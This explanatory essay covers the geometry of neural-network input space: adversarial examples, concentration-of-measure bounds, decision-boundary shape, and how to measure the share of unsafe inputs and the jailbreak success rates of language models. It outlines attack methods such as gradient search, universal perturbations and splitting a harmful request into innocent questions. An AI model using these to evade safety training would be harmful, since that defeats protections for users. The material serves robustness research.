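# The geometry of neural network input space and the volume of inputs that lead to harmful outputs

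## What would it mean to measure a network's unsafe inputs?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure fits to data. An image classifier labels a picture, for example as "cat" or "truck", and a language model continues a piece of text. Both can do very well on the inputs people normally give them and still fail badly on others. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described pairs of images that look the same to a person but that a classifier labels differently. Similarly, jailbreaks are prompts that get past a language model's safety training and make it produce text that its developer forbids.

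These failures show that part of the network's input space, the set of all inputs it can receive, leads to wrong or harmful outputs. Researchers can ask how large that part is, how close it comes to ordinary inputs, and whether it shrinks as networks improve. The answers depend on how "large", "close" and "harmful" are defined, and for language models "harmful" is the hardest to define.

### Images and token strings as points in a space

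A colour image in the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. If every value runs from 0 to 1, the image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube, and the whole cube is the input space. Image files usually allow 256 levels per value, which gives about 10⁷³⁹⁸ distinct images.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A sentence is roughly 20 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different strings of that length. A token can't be changed by one per cent, as a pixel's brightness can, so a common measure of the distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, called the Hamming distance.

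A classifier divides its input space into decision regions, which meet at decision boundaries. Each region contains all the inputs that receive one label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, or in a way that should not matter, so that the network gives a wrong or forbidden output. In a classifier, the alteration moves the input across a decision boundary. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) treats adversarial examples as a natural by-product of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions.

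The exact definition matters, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares three that were then in use. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, h for the network's label and c for the correct label. Under the prediction-change definition, the alteration succeeds if h(x′) differs from h(x). The corrupted-instance definition compares h(x′) with c(x), the correct label of the original, and the error-region definition compares it with c(x′), the correct label of the altered input. All three agree when the network labels the original correctly and the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, as with an imperceptible change to a photograph. They can disagree when the alteration changes the correct label. If someone repaints a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, and the network's label changes from "cat" to "dog", only the error-region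 definition counts the new label as correct. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that some proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable establish only that the prediction can change, while others establish that the network mislabels the altered input.

The error region is suited to measuring volume because it is the same set of points whatever input an attacker starts from. But it is defined only where a correct answer exists, which is a small part of the 3,072-dimensional cube, since almost every point in the cube looks like coloured static that no person would label.

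The unsafe set generalizes the error region. It contains every input whose output breaks a stated safety condition, according to a stated judge. A classifier's judge compares the output with the correct label, while a language model's judge is a person or another program that evaluates the reply. Language models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful reply the next. The definition then needs a threshold. For example, a prompt might count as unsafe if its harmful continuation mass, the total probability of harmful replies to it, exceeds one in a thousand. The unsafe set contains inputs, unlike the reachable set, which contains the outputs that some allowed prompt can make the model produce.

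### Share, distance and effort

One person can call a model safe and another can call it easy to break, and both can be right, because they may have different quantities in mind. One is the share of unsafe inputs, which is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution is unsafe. Another is the distance from an ordinary input to the nearest unsafe one. A third is the effort a particular search method needs to find an unsafe input, measured in attempts, computing time or skilled labour.

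*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which a network's errors were too rare for 20 million random samples to detect, but were close to typical inputs and took modest effort to find with access to the network's gradients. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point comes from. After training on 50 million points, it classified 20 million fresh random points without error. The researchers then used gradient search, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping each point on its own sphere. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random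 points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The 0.18 figure is an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. Finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

A simpler calculation shows that the nearest error can be much closer to an image than its noisy copies are, even when few of those copies are misclassified. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers a classifier with a flat decision boundary and adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each of an image's 3,072 numbers. The noisy copies lie at a distance of about 5.54 from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of them wrong, the nearest error is only about 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. The noise is spread over 3,072 dimensions, but only the part pointing straight at the boundary affects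 whether a copy crosses it. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds 0.23 about 1% of the time. Curved boundaries require a more general argument based on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, even a set of small measure can be close to many points, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for error sets.

A shrunken cube illustrates the same point without any network. A cube with sides 1% shorter than those of the 3,072-dimensional input space, placed at its centre, fills 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. The margin around it is 0.005 wide on each side. A uniformly random image has about 31 of its 3,072 values in that margin and lies roughly 0.016 from the inner cube, while two random images typically lie more than 22 apart. If the inner cube were the unsafe set, random sampling would practically never hit it, but nearly every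 input would be very close to it, and moving each value slightly towards mid-grey would bring any image inside.

A tiny fraction of token strings can still be an enormous number. If only 10⁻⁵⁰ of the 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens were unsafe, there would be 10⁵⁰ unsafe strings. But a tester who tried a billion random strings per second would need about 10⁴¹ seconds, on average, to find one, which is far longer than the age of the universe (less than 10¹⁸ seconds).

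How hard it is to find unsafe strings depends on how they are arranged. Suppose the unsafe strings are all those that begin with one particular ten-token phrase. There are 10⁵⁰ of them, and a typical string is ten substitutions away from the set. If the same number of unsafe strings were scattered at random, their share of all strings would be the same, and the nearest one to a typical string would usually be about nine substitutions away. But an attacker who learns the phrase needs only one attempt to find a string in the first set, and no comparable shortcut exists for the scattered set. The effort required therefore depends on what the searcher knows as well as on the set. Developers report this effort as the resources used in a search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal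 jailbreaks.

Robust accuracy, the standard score for image classifiers, combines all three quantities. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines it as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation of a stated size causes a wrong label. For CIFAR-10, the paper uses the common limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, on the change to any one of an image's 3,072 numbers. The allowed neighbourhood of an image fills at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the cube, but this is still far too much to search exhaustively, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. The result is a share of test images, based on a distance and estimated with limited effort. Salvatore and his co-authors point out that the estimate can only be too high, because a better attack might succeed where these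 failed.

### How the share depends on the measure

Calculating the share of inputs that are unsafe requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of inputs. The uniform measure, which treats all inputs of a given format alike, is the obvious mathematical choice, but it is a poor guide to the inputs a network receives in practice. A uniformly random string of 20 tokens is almost always a series of unrelated fragments that no user would send. The inner cube in the previous example has a uniform volume of only 4 parts in 10¹⁴, but it contains every photograph without very dark or very bright pixel values.

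A second measure is based on the inputs of real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates it. OpenAI samples past ChatGPT conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, has a new model write the next reply, and has another model grade that reply. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations. The usual safety tests instead use prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures, which the paper describes as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs".

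The difference is large even for a single model and a single type of content. On the challenging prompts in the GPT-5.6 system card, about 5.2% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, broke OpenAI's policy on sexual content. On simulated ordinary traffic, the estimate was 0.07%, about seventy times lower. For harassment, the estimate on ordinary traffic was 8.6 violations per 100,000 conversation turns. Failure rates can be much higher on prompts designed to attack the model, though the available figures are for another kind of harm. On a set of jailbreak prompts requesting forbidden help with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59%, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%.

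None of these measures is neutral. The users' measure changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may account for part of this. The sample size also limits how rare a failure this measure can detect. In a study of about 100,000 public chatbot conversations, OpenAI noted that a single observed failure corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and that a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at all. An attacker's measure depends on which model the attacker practised on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the lower refusal rates of the company's older models on one fixed set of jailbreaks to the prompts having been designed to break earlier models.

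Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack produces the unwanted output, is meaningful only with a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. They cite a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 on the same model. The first method counted as successful on a request if any of 392 replies was harmful, whereas the second had one reply per request.

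### Deciding what is harmful

For images, it is usually easy to tell whether an output is wrong. A picture of a cat has a correct label, and a limit such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel keeps the attacker from changing what the picture shows. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that when the output is free text, "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker has no natural limit. The limit for images exists to preserve the content of the input, but a harmful text is harmful whatever prompt produced it. Attackers may use role play, long conversations and strings of gibberish, so distance from an ordinary input loses much of its meaning.

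Even a context-free rule, such as never outputting instructions for explosives, may not make the task easier. Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent questions. The rules also depend partly on context. OpenAI applies stricter limits on sexual content to users it believes to be under 18, so the same reply can be acceptable for one user and a violation for another.

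Some inputs meet a definition of harm without revealing any weakness in the model. For example, a prompt can contain a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. Rando and colleagues use this case to show that "any input that leads to harmful content" is too broad a definition. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, in which the judge checks whether the reply helps towards the harmful goal beyond what the prompt already contained. Requests can also be wrongly labelled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study and found that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case.

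Human raters do not always agree on which outputs are harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), an evaluation of harms to disabled people, raters labelled replies as harmful or safe. Their average kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They disagreed on 143 of 525 cases. The harm rate was 17.5% among the cases they agreed on, and 23.6% across all cases after a fifth rater decided the rest.

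Large studies mostly rely on language models as judges, and the evidence on them is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between two judges from different model families on the harmfulness of replies to 300 requests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement across several languages, and warns that judges which call nearly everything "safe" will agree often without being reliable. Judges can also agree and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on the outputs of models under attack, and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. An automatic judge had flagged 6,642 outputs as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Because the sample contained only flagged outputs, it is weak evidence of how judges perform on everyday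 replies. Such errors are still a problem for any search, because an attacker who tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever the judge flags will also keep the outputs it flagged by mistake.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such mistakes. Let α be the true rate of harmful outputs, TPR the fraction of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and FPR the fraction of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge wrongly flags more harmless outputs from the first system and misses more harmful outputs from the second.

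For a small unsafe set, the second term dominates. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, the measured rate will be about 1%, a thousand times too high. The judge behind OpenAI's harassment estimate produced 8.6 flags per 100,000 turns, so by the same formula it cannot have flagged harmless turns much more often than that. The total alone is not enough to determine how many of those flags were correct.

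## What shape are the boundaries between a network's decisions?

Many image classifiers consist of layers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the first layer, the inputs at which a unit switches on or off form a hyperplane, the high-dimensional counterpart of a line in a plane. These hyperplanes cut the input space into pieces, just as three lines can cut a plane into seven. Within each piece, the same units are on, so the layer acts as a single linear function. Units in later layers cut the space further, but their dividing surfaces bend where they cross a surface from an earlier layer.

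The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest. Inside a piece every score is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat there and can bend only at the edge of the piece. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) therefore defines the boundary's curvature by the angle between neighbouring flat parts. If the parts are small enough, the boundary can look smoothly curved, like a geodesic dome.

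### How many flat pieces there are

A network with more pieces can have a more intricate boundary. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ pieces, because each unit is either on or off. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that the largest possible number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. In their construction, each layer folds the space like a sheet of paper. For example, taking the absolute value of a coordinate lays the negative half of the space over the positive half. Any line a later layer draws on the folded sheet then appears in several places once the sheet is unfolded. By their formula, a network with two inputs and five layers of eight units can have more than 2.4 million pieces, while a single layer of 40 units can have at most 821.

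Typical networks have far fewer pieces than this maximum, because the folding requires carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, examined a similar design whose output is a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and constants removed much of this structure. They also proved that in a network with random weights, the number of pieces along a line is, on average, proportional to the number of units. This is because a typical unit's weighted sum does not rise and fall often enough to switch the unit on and off many times. When they trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the number of pieces along a line stayed within a small factor of the number of units.

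Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimate that a network with N units divides a two-dimensional slice of the input space into about N²/2 pieces, regardless of depth. For the 40 units above, that is about 800 pieces, compared with a possible 2.4 million. Their measurements stayed close to the estimate during training, even when the networks had to memorise random data.

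The whole input space may still contain many pieces. The general bound grows as N raised to the power of the input dimension, and it is 2ᴺ for a network with fewer units than input dimensions. The number of pieces can also overstate a network's complexity. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many pieces in trained networks are redundant because the network computes similar functions on them.

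### Whether a decision region is connected

A decision region usually contains many of these pieces, and counting them does not show whether the region is connected or split into separate parts. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested this by looking for paths between inputs with the same label. Their algorithm checks sample points along the straight line between two inputs. If any point has a different label, the algorithm takes the midpoint of the line and, if that has the wrong label, moves it by the smallest change it can find that restores the right one. It then repeats the procedure on the segments on either side of this point until every sampled point has the right label.

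The researchers applied this algorithm to CaffeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, using 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three settings. In the first, both inputs were ordinary photographs with the same predicted label. In the second, one input was a photograph from another class, altered so that the network gave it the same label as the other input. In the third, one input was random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair. This suggests that images that fool the network belong to the same connected region as ordinary photographs with the same predicted label. A later section covers how large the confidently classified part of such a region is.

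The regions where a network assigns a single label are connected but not convex, so a blend of images from one region can fall outside it. Blends of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

A connected region can have holes, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface that had that label throughout. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers. The surfaces could pass through points that are not valid images, and the method checked labels down to a spacing of about half a grey level per pixel. In a test region with a known hole, the method detected the hole when its radius was half a grey level or more and missed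 it when the radius was a quarter or less.

Neither study rules out small, isolated pockets, because both started from a limited sample of inputs. Connectedness is also not a measure of safety, because a connected region can still have a boundary very close to most of the photographs in it.

### Mostly flat, with a few shared curves

Fawzi and his co-authors also measured how the boundary bends near real images. They found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small classifiers, LeNet and NiN. They then computed the principal curvatures there, which describe how strongly a surface bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Most were close to zero, so the boundary was nearly flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

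Many of the curved directions were the same from one image to the next. The researchers extracted common directions from 100 training images and tested them on LeNet with 1,000 other images. The boundary curved much more along the leading common directions than along random ones. LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise confined to the first 200 common directions than to noise perpendicular to them.

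Adversarial changes point disproportionately into this 200-dimensional subspace. For LeNet, the part of an adversarial change inside the subspace was 0.64 times as long as the whole change, compared with 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two images. Squared lengths add up across perpendicular directions, so the subspace contained about 41% of an adversarial change's squared length in only 6.5% of the dimensions. The low figure for image differences fits the earlier finding that a straight line between two images of one class usually stays inside the region.

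Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, report that earlier curvature estimates, including those by members of Fawzi's group, contained errors. Their corrected method requires a smooth network, so they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth alternative. They still found that the boundary curved much more in directions chosen to reach it quickly than in random directions. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the images. In these experiments, the training method affected the boundary's curvature and distance from the images more than the architecture or the accuracy did.

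### Why one change can fool a network on many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that cause errors when added to most natural images, so an attacker does not always need to design a new change for each image. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns with at most 4% of an image's norm, a measure of its overall size, changed the label of around 80% of images or more.

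The 2016 paper found that the shortest routes from different images to the boundary are strongly correlated and lie largely in a low-dimensional subspace. A step within that subspace therefore moves many images towards an error at once, which helps explain why a universal pattern can be smaller than random noise that causes the same number of errors. If the boundaries near different images were oriented independently of each other, the best universal pattern would have to be about as large as that noise.

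Curvature provides a second explanation. A step parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but if the boundary bends towards the image, a long enough step in the direction of the bend does. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that universal patterns exist when the boundaries near most images bend inwards along a shared subspace, and reports experiments in which deep networks meet this condition. A universal pattern is usually at least as large as the smallest change that causes an error on a particular image, but the attacker has to compute it only once.

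### How many directions lead to an error

Researchers have also counted how many perpendicular directions lead from one image to an error. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used a formula based on the gradient of the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. Suppose a fraction α of the loss increase from a step straight along the gradient is enough to cause an error. If the loss is roughly linear over this distance, there are at most 1/α² perpendicular steps of the same length that each cause an error, as long as this does not exceed the input dimension. For example, if a fifth of the increase is enough, there are up to 25 such steps. The researchers constructed these steps and checked whether each one changed the label.

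In a fully connected network, every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. For one trained on MNIST, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. On average, 24.87 of them also fooled a second network that they had not used to construct the steps. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%, so the errors fill a continuous space between the directions. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had only 15.18 directions on average, of which 2.24 also fooled the second network.

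These counts depend on the maximum step length, which was 5 in a space where each of 784 pixels runs from 0 to 1. Under the linear approximation, doubling that length quadruples the count. A high count does not require a complicated boundary, since 25 mutually perpendicular steps of length 5 can reach even a perfectly flat boundary at a distance of 1. Nor does a count of 25 or 44 mean that the error region has only that many dimensions, because away from its boundary the region extends in every direction of the input space.

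Paiton and his co-authors used shorter steps. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest change that caused an error, then for the shortest one perpendicular to those already found, repeating this for up to 50 changes. For an ordinarily trained network, each of the first ten directions reached an error within a distance of 0.5 for every image, and even the fiftieth change was hard to see. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly in most of the space between these directions, although the measurements excluded crossings outside the valid range of pixel values. The team concludes that adversarial examples are not the isolated points that some early work had suggested.

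### Measuring the area of a boundary

These studies look at the boundary near individual images. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) instead estimate how much boundary a larger part of the input space contains, in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. In an n-dimensional input space, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so its "volume" corresponds to the area of a surface in ordinary space. They expected a simpler network to have a smaller boundary volume.

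Computing the area directly is impractical, so they measure a thin tube around the boundary, consisting of all points within a small distance ε of it. A sheet of paper works the same way, since dividing its volume by its thickness gives its area. For a smooth surface, a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of the tube as

V(ε) = 2ε (A + ε²k₂/3 + …),

where A is the area and k₂ depends on the curvature. When ε is very small the curvature terms nearly vanish, and the volume is close to 2εA. ReLU boundaries have creases and are not smooth, so for them the authors rely on the boundary being close to a smooth surface.

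The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Draw 100,000 random points from a chosen part of the input space.
2. From each point, try to change the label by moving every pixel value by at most ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Count the fraction of points whose label changes, which estimates the share of the chosen part that the tube fills.

The number of points needed for a given precision does not depend on the dimension. However, the attack in the second step can miss a nearby boundary, so apart from sampling error, the estimate can be too low but not too high. The attack also limits the change to each pixel, whereas Weyl's formula uses straight-line distance. The paper shows that for randomly oriented flat boundaries in high dimensions, the two distances differ by a nearly constant factor, which does not affect comparisons between networks. To apply this result to real networks,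 the paper cites the finding by Fawzi and colleagues that boundaries near data are mostly flat.

They define the measurement for three parts of the input space: the whole cube of possible inputs, small boxes around the training images, and boxes around points on the boundary between classes. They find these boundary points by repeatedly halving the line between two training images with different labels. They report no detailed results for the whole cube because the measurements were too noisy.

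The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each type of network, the authors trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates. The dropout rate is the fraction of units switched off at random during training to prevent overfitting. In convolutional networks, the boundary area near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the area was smallest at a rate of about 0.3, and accuracy was highest at 0.3 to 0.4. Between the classes, however, the area generally grew as dropout increased, even while accuracy was improving. The paper's summary, that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy, therefore fits only the measurements near the training images.

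Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, the area between classes fell as dropout increased under one training algorithm but rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy coincided with a maximum of that area, while on CIFAR-10 it coincided with several minima in noisy data. Burfitt and colleagues still see a link between accuracy and turning points in one of the two measurements, but the measurement and the type of turning point, maximum or minimum, vary from case to case, so boundary area is a poor general predictor of accuracy.

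Boundary area also doesn't determine the volume of an unsafe region. A flat boundary that cuts through a unit cube parallel to one face has area 1 wherever it lies, but the region on one side of it may fill half the cube or a millionth of it. And much of a classifier's boundary separates classes that should be separate, such as cats and dogs. The tube measures the share of inputs that lie close to a change of label, but not the share that receive a wrong label. A later section describes methods for measuring that share.

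## How can a tiny error region lie close to almost every input?

In a high-dimensional space, a thin layer around a boundary can contain nearly every point. If half of an ordinary sphere of radius 1 is painted and the paint is then extended by 0.1 along the surface, it covers 55% of the sphere. A formula in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same extension on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than one part in seven million unpainted. This is because the squared coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018. Almost every point therefore lies within 0.1 of the equator, whichever equator is chosen.

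This is an example of concentration of measure. The general definition needs a space, a distance and a probability measure μ. The expansion A_b of a set A contains every point within distance b of A. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the space that can remain outside A_b when A has a measure of at least one half:

α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(A_b) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }.

A space is concentrated if α(b) is close to zero at distances that are short compared with the typical distance between two points.

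The definition concerns sets that fill half the space, but a good classifier's error region is much smaller. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows how to apply it to smaller regions. Suppose the error region E has measure greater than α(b), and let S be the set of inputs further than b from E. If S had measure at least one half, expanding it by b would miss at most α(b) of the space. E is larger than that, so the expanded set would overlap E, and some point of S would lie within b of an error, which contradicts the definition of S. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The definition now applies to this larger set, and expanding it by a further distance b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) of the space.

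The argument holds for any network and for a set E of any shape. Mahloujifar and his co-authors point out that E can be any set of unwanted inputs, so the argument applies equally to an unsafe set. The distance b depends only on the space and the measure.

### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise allows an exact calculation, which generalises the flat-boundary example from the first section. If the noise has standard deviation s in each value and the boundary lies at distance d from the image, the error rate m is Φ(−d/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

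d = −s Φ⁻¹(m).

For error regions of other shapes, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets with the same probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded by a given distance. If a set has probability Φ(a), expanding it by a distance r raises its probability to at least Φ(a + r/s), which reaches one half when r = −sa. So for any error region with probability m below one half, the median noisy copy lies at most −sΦ⁻¹(m) from an error.

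At an error rate of 1%, this limit is 2.3s, while the noise in 3,072 dimensions has a typical length of s√3072, or about 55s. Making errors ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million, only roughly doubles the limit to 4.75s, which is still about 12 times shorter than the noise. The error rate would have to fall to about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ for the limit to be as long as the noise.

The limit applies to the noisy copies, but the original image can be much further from an error. Almost all noisy copies lie near a sphere of radius 55s around the original. If the errors were all the points more than about 57s from the original, the error rate would again be 1%. The median noisy copy would be less than 2s from an error, but the original would be about 57s from one.

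Real classifiers do not seem to have error regions like that. The paper tested models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran a gradient search from each copy. For the five models, the median distances to an error were close to the theoretical limit. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10 mainly by making errors in noise rarer. The flat-boundary formula also gave roughly the right distance for most of the original images. One exception was an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, which resisted small changes better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise.

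### Theorems about whole data distributions

Noisy copies of an image follow a Gaussian distribution by construction. A similar theorem about the images themselves requires an assumption about how they are distributed.

Gilmer and colleagues assume that the data are uniform on each of the two concentric spheres described earlier. They prove that, in n dimensions, a classifier with error rate m on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about −Φ⁻¹(m)/√n. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.30 for an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on this task. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit. Error rate and average distance were related in nearly the same way in an eight-layer network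 with 29 million parameters as in a much simpler network.

Mahloujifar and colleagues cover many more spaces, including those where an input has n independent components and distance is the number of components that differ. Michel Talagrand proved that if a set in such a space has measure m, at most e^(−b²/n)/m of the space is more than b changes away from it. With 3,072 independent pixel values and an error rate of 1%, changing at most 128 values is enough to turn at least half of all inputs into errors.

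A uniformly random token string meets the independence condition exactly. If 1% of all 1,000-token strings are unsafe, at least half of all such strings lie within 73 substitutions of an unsafe one. If the unsafe share is only 10⁻⁵⁰, at least half still lie within 341 substitutions. For the 20-token strings considered earlier, the inequality is uninformative at a share of 10⁻⁵⁰, because the number of substitutions it gives exceeds the length of the string. The inequality also doesn't apply directly to real prompts, because each word in them depends on the others.

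*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that when an input's components are independent, an attacker can also find such changes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The guarantee holds if the error region's share shrinks like the inverse of a power of that length, but not if it shrinks exponentially.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator turns a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Smoothness here means, in the simplest case, that moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt. Any classifier of the pictures also divides up the latent vectors, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them. If no class contains more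 than half the pictures, the share of pictures within distance η of a picture with a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If the pictures are scaled to have the same average norm as the latent vectors, a typical picture has a norm of about √d. When L is 1, a change of 2L is about a fifth of that norm for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

This theorem concerns only changes of label, so it applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes, and to human judgement too. The paper concludes that if small changes do not fool people, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space cannot be an accurate model of natural images.

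Shafahi and colleagues work directly in the cube of possible images. They assume that the density of each class, relative to the uniform measure, never exceeds some number U. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to a class, then a random member of that class is either misclassified already or lies within straight-line distance ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

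1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* gives the corrected exponent used here. If a class is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U is 10, and at least 93% of its members are either misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an input given another label. For comparison, opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart when n is 3,072. The result has little bearing on attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, because a short straight-line step may change a few values by a large amount.

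The cube theorem holds even for a perfect classifier, because it expands the region outside the class instead of the error region, and the region outside the class fills at least half the cube. But if the classifier is right at every point of the cube, the nearby input with another label belongs to another class. The theorem then shows that the classes lie close together, and there is no error under the error-region definition.

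The distance between classes can also directly limit robustness. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, considers two equally common classes and an attacker who can move an input up to a fixed distance. Suppose 40% of the inputs in each class have a partner in the other class within that distance, and no input has two partners. No classifier can protect both members of a pair, since the attacker can replace either one with the other. Every classifier therefore fails under attack on at least 20% of inputs. If the classes are far enough apart, there are no such pairs and this limit disappears.

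### How robust classifiers remain possible

The cube theorem guarantees little when U is very large, which happens when a class is packed into a small volume. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier requires this kind of packing, and calls such classes "concentrated". *The Role of Input Dimensionality* calls them "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. A class is localised if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most C·e^(−an), where n is the dimension and C and a are constants.

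The proof relies on the fact that shrinking a high-dimensional region slightly removes almost all its volume, as happened with the cube in the first section. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, for example, keeps only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 0.1. An input that is safe against changes of size ε must lie at least ε inside the region with its label, so the safe inputs have to fit into what remains after the region shrinks by ε. If a classifier is safe on nearly all the data, at least one class must therefore be localised, and if the classes are equally common, all of them must be.

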